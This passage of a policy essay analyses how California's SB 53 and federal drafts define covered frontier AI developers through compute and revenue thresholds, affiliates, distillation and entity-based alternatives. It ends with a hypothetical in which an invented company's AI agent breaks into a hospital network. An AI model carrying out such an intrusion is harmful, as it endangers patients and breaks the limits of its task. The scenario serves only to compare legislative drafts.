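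Those numbers should grow quickly if training runs keep getting larger. In a 2025 forecast, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. They estimated that a relative threshold, covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would catch only about 14 to 16 new models a year.

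A class expected to grow this much is not closed. When legislators wrote SB 1047, no publicly known model had clearly passed 10^26, so the threshold could hardly have been a disguised description of one company. Maryland legislators, by contrast, set their 10,000-worker threshold with Wal-Mart in mind. The revenue test is also open, although politics helped set it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) records that the bill's supporters raised it from $100 million to $500 million in response to opponents, which helped developers with revenue between those figures.

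The thresholds can also miss a company that legislators worry about. Outside estimates put V3, the model behind DeepSeek's chatbot, at about 3 × 10^24 operations, below the EU threshold and far below California's. Congress barred DeepSeek from the Pentagon by naming it, and no computing threshold then in use would have had the same effect.

### What Anthropic's figures mean in California

The forecasts rest on outsiders' estimates of training compute, which may be too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published some of the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026. He wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

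Whether those models fall outside SB 53 depends on how the law counts computing power. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards, is a growing part of training, so a figure for the original run alone would prove little. But according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the company's figure includes the later training.

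If that is right, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not frontier models under California law. Anthropic is almost certainly still a large frontier developer, because its revenue is far above $500 million and the definition covers anyone who "has trained" even one model above the threshold, however long ago. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the LessWrong post, guesses that the company's largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, took more than 10^26 operations to train.

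As a result, SB 53 covers Anthropic but not most of its models. The framework that Anthropic must publish only has to address its frontier models, and only those models require a published report before release. Anthropic could therefore release a model that outperformed most of its rivals' models without having to publish a report on it. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its main releases anyway, but one purpose of SB 53 was to keep the public from having to depend on that choice.

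The count also depends on how a company produces its next model. Suppose the original run took 6 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning took another 2 × 10^25. The released model's total is 8 × 10^25, below the threshold. If the company then continues training the same model with another 3 × 10^25 operations, the next version's total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and it becomes a frontier model.

The company could instead train a new, smaller model on the first one's answers, a technique called distillation. The count would then probably restart from zero, because the new model is not a modification of the old one. SB 53 does not settle whether the computing used to produce those answers counts. The European Commission's 2025 guidance generally counts it, and the New York legislature's original bill expressly covered distilled models. A developer near the threshold in California therefore has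 a reason to prefer distillation, though it would probably choose the method for its lower cost anyway.

If algorithms keep improving, a new developer might reach the frontier without passing 10^26 operations in training, and would then have no obligations under SB 53. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) anticipated this problem. When progress came mostly from larger training runs, regulators could follow it by tracking chips and energy, and could roughly predict the next model's abilities. That became harder once progress began to come from other sources.

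California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions so that they still describe developers "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The department must also consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Developers can predict their training compute because they plan their large runs, but Kaplan's disclosure suggests that outsiders have trouble verifying it. Nesov, who follows such numbers closely, had estimated that the original training of one Claude generation used about 3 × 10^26 operations.

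Only the legislature can act on the department's advice. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but the sponsors replaced that power with the yearly recommendations. That change matters more now than it did in 2025. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later policy, but the law can't collect much from models it doesn't cover. In November the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards. If those standards use the same definition, they won't cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations either.

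### Training in a separate company

SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning companies that control it, are controlled by it, or are under common control with it. A company therefore can't avoid the law's revenue threshold by moving its training into a subsidiary that sells nothing, because the parent's revenue would make the subsidiary a large frontier developer.

The law combines affiliates' revenue but not their computing. To meet the definition, a developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and a sister company improves it with another 3 × 10^25. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 is above the threshold, but neither company exceeds it alone. The wording protects businesses that adapt somebody else's model, which seems sensible, but it may also protect a group that divides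 the work between its own companies. A court could well treat the two companies as one developer, just as the D.C. Circuit refused to let SBC escape its duties through a subsidiary. The legislature could remove the doubt by adding up affiliates' computing.

An independent start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product could train a model using more than 10^26 operations. It would then be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would have no duty to publish a framework. A joint venture like TikTok's might not count as an affiliate of its original owner if that owner didn't control it.

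### The federal drafts

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models, and the argument over where to set the threshold has continued with the drafts of 2026. In June, Anthropic asked for government authority to block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill written by the company. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

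The draft classifies models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that this would eventually cover "most of Silicon Valley". In late November he added that the cutoff was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations of leading models, and that the costs could give well-funded laboratories an edge over smaller developers (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

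Kaplan's figures, published a few days later, weaken the comparison. If some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier used less than 10^26, they used less than ten times the 10^25 threshold. Sacks's argument about the future is stronger, because computing gets cheaper and ordinary start-ups will eventually pass any fixed number. His suspicion of the drafter is also reasonable, since a large company can afford compliance more easily than its smaller competitors. But Congress could exempt start-ups with a revenue test and keep the lower threshold.

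Federal officials are also considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, modelled on the industry bodies that supervise stockbrokers. In the version described in a Lawfare essay, its rules would legally bind every frontier developer, a term that would still have to be defined. Developers could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

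Before SB 53 passed, Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later joined the White House, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, proposed a way round much of this difficulty. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they argue that a law should apply to companies based on characteristics of the company itself, as many financial rules do. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

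One of their arguments is that models are a poor unit of regulation. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. The model did much better than earlier ones at mathematics and coding. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. These models also improve when they use more computing power to answer a question, and a count of training operations doesn't include that power.

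Counting the operations is difficult too. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to include those used for failed runs, for experiments that added nothing, and for generating data with one model for another. If a model keeps learning after release, much of its everyday use might count as training. States could decide these questions differently, so the same model could be "frontier" in one state and not in another.

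Some dangers do not come from a single model. A company might fail to protect an algorithm that a foreign government wants to steal, or hire somebody who sabotages its safety systems. Many small models working together might do what one large model could. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that companies covered by the law report regularly on new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of their models, and disclose major decisions in the meantime. Nobody would then have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

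They also argued that nobody had devised a better technical trigger than computing power, and a more recent candidate has similar problems. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories agree on voluntary limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, a difference that came from the later training. A statute that relied on loss alone would not account for such gains.

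A company could try to avoid a spending test by dividing its research among several firms, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat such firms as one company, for instance with the rules on common control in banking, and that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be easy to notice. This is convincing for wholly owned subsidiaries but less so for joint ventures with real outside investors, as ByteDance's 19.9% stake in the new TikTok showed.

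They take more seriously the objection that a cheap model from a small company could become dangerous. They admit they have no very good answer, and say only that the largest developers would still need their own rules. The gap matters more if Kaplan is right about how little computing power a leading model now needs, because a company spending well under $1 billion may soon be able to match what the leaders released a year or two earlier. A spending test would at least cover all of Anthropic's models, whatever computing power was used to train them.

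The sample wording also brings back some of the vagueness it was meant to avoid. It covers research aimed at models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing" typical human cognition, and accountants would have to separate that work from a technology company's other research. But research budgets are easier to audit than training runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American firms at the frontier at five to ten. A law covering so few firms would be suspected of singling them out, but spending is a relevant criterion that other firms could come to meet, much like turnover in the EU's Digital Markets Act.

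### One duty, drafted three ways

Suppose an AI agent made by Corvane, an invented company, breaks into a hospital's network. Five rivals sell models of similar ability. A state legislature wants developers to publish the results of their tests for catastrophic risk before they release a new model. It could write any of these:

- Named: the duty applies to Corvane and any successor to its AI business.
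- Threshold: the duty applies to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue the year before. It covers all of that developer's new models.
- Designation: the duty applies to any developer that the state's technology department lists because its models are among the most capable available. The department must give notice, hear the company and publish its reasons.

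None of these looks much like punishment without trial. Having to publish test results is not a traditional legislative punishment, and the duty has an obvious safety purpose. The draft that names Corvane would become vulnerable if legislators added a finding that the company had been negligent and made it pay for past conduct, as New York did to Con Ed. A developer on the department's list would have to challenge the hearing or the department's reasons instead, because the department is not a legislature.

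The named draft would probably survive an equal-treatment challenge in federal court, because a state may start with the company whose product caused the harm. The special-law clauses in state constitutions are a greater danger, because the threshold draft is good evidence that a general law could address the same problem. Some state courts would still uphold the named draft if the hospital break-in really set Corvane apart, but that is harder to show because its rivals have similar models.

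A free speech challenge is the hardest for all three laws to survive, since each makes a company publish something. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California rule that made online businesses report on how their services might expose children to harmful content, because it thought the state was forcing them to give opinions on a contested subject. A developer would make the same argument about having to report on catastrophic risk. The legislature can make such a challenge less likely to succeed by requiring test results, which are facts about a product, and not the company's own judgement of how safe the product is.

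Corvane has another argument against the named draft, because a court would ask, as in Murdoch's case, why five similar companies may stay silent. Under the designation draft, the department might list a developer that had criticised the governor, and that developer could then argue retaliation, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon.

Federal law can preempt a state AI law however the state chooses which developers to cover. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot displace a state statute by itself. If Congress passed a law on frontier safety reports that overrode state rules, it could preempt all three drafts.

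Corvane could escape the named draft as ByteDance did, by letting a joint venture that it did not control release the models. The legislature could close most of that gap by covering any model that Corvane trained "in whole or in part", a phrase from the Kaspersky ban. The threshold draft already adds up affiliates' revenue, and would have to add up their computing power too. Under the designation draft, the department could list the joint venture, but the notice and hearing might take months, and the venture could release a model in the meantime.

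The named draft would become outdated soonest. If a rival overtook Corvane, the better model would come with no published tests, and a sunset clause would only remove the duty sooner. The threshold draft would last longer but could miss a newcomer that trained very efficiently. A list kept by an official could cover both the rival and the newcomer, if the official kept it up to date. Officials may neglect this power, as with the TikTok law, so the legislature should give the department a yearly deadline for publishing its list.

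Of these drafts, the threshold is the safest starting point, and the legislature could improve it by letting the department add or remove developers under published criteria. Developers near the threshold would then know less about their duties in advance, but the department could give several months' notice before an addition takes effect.
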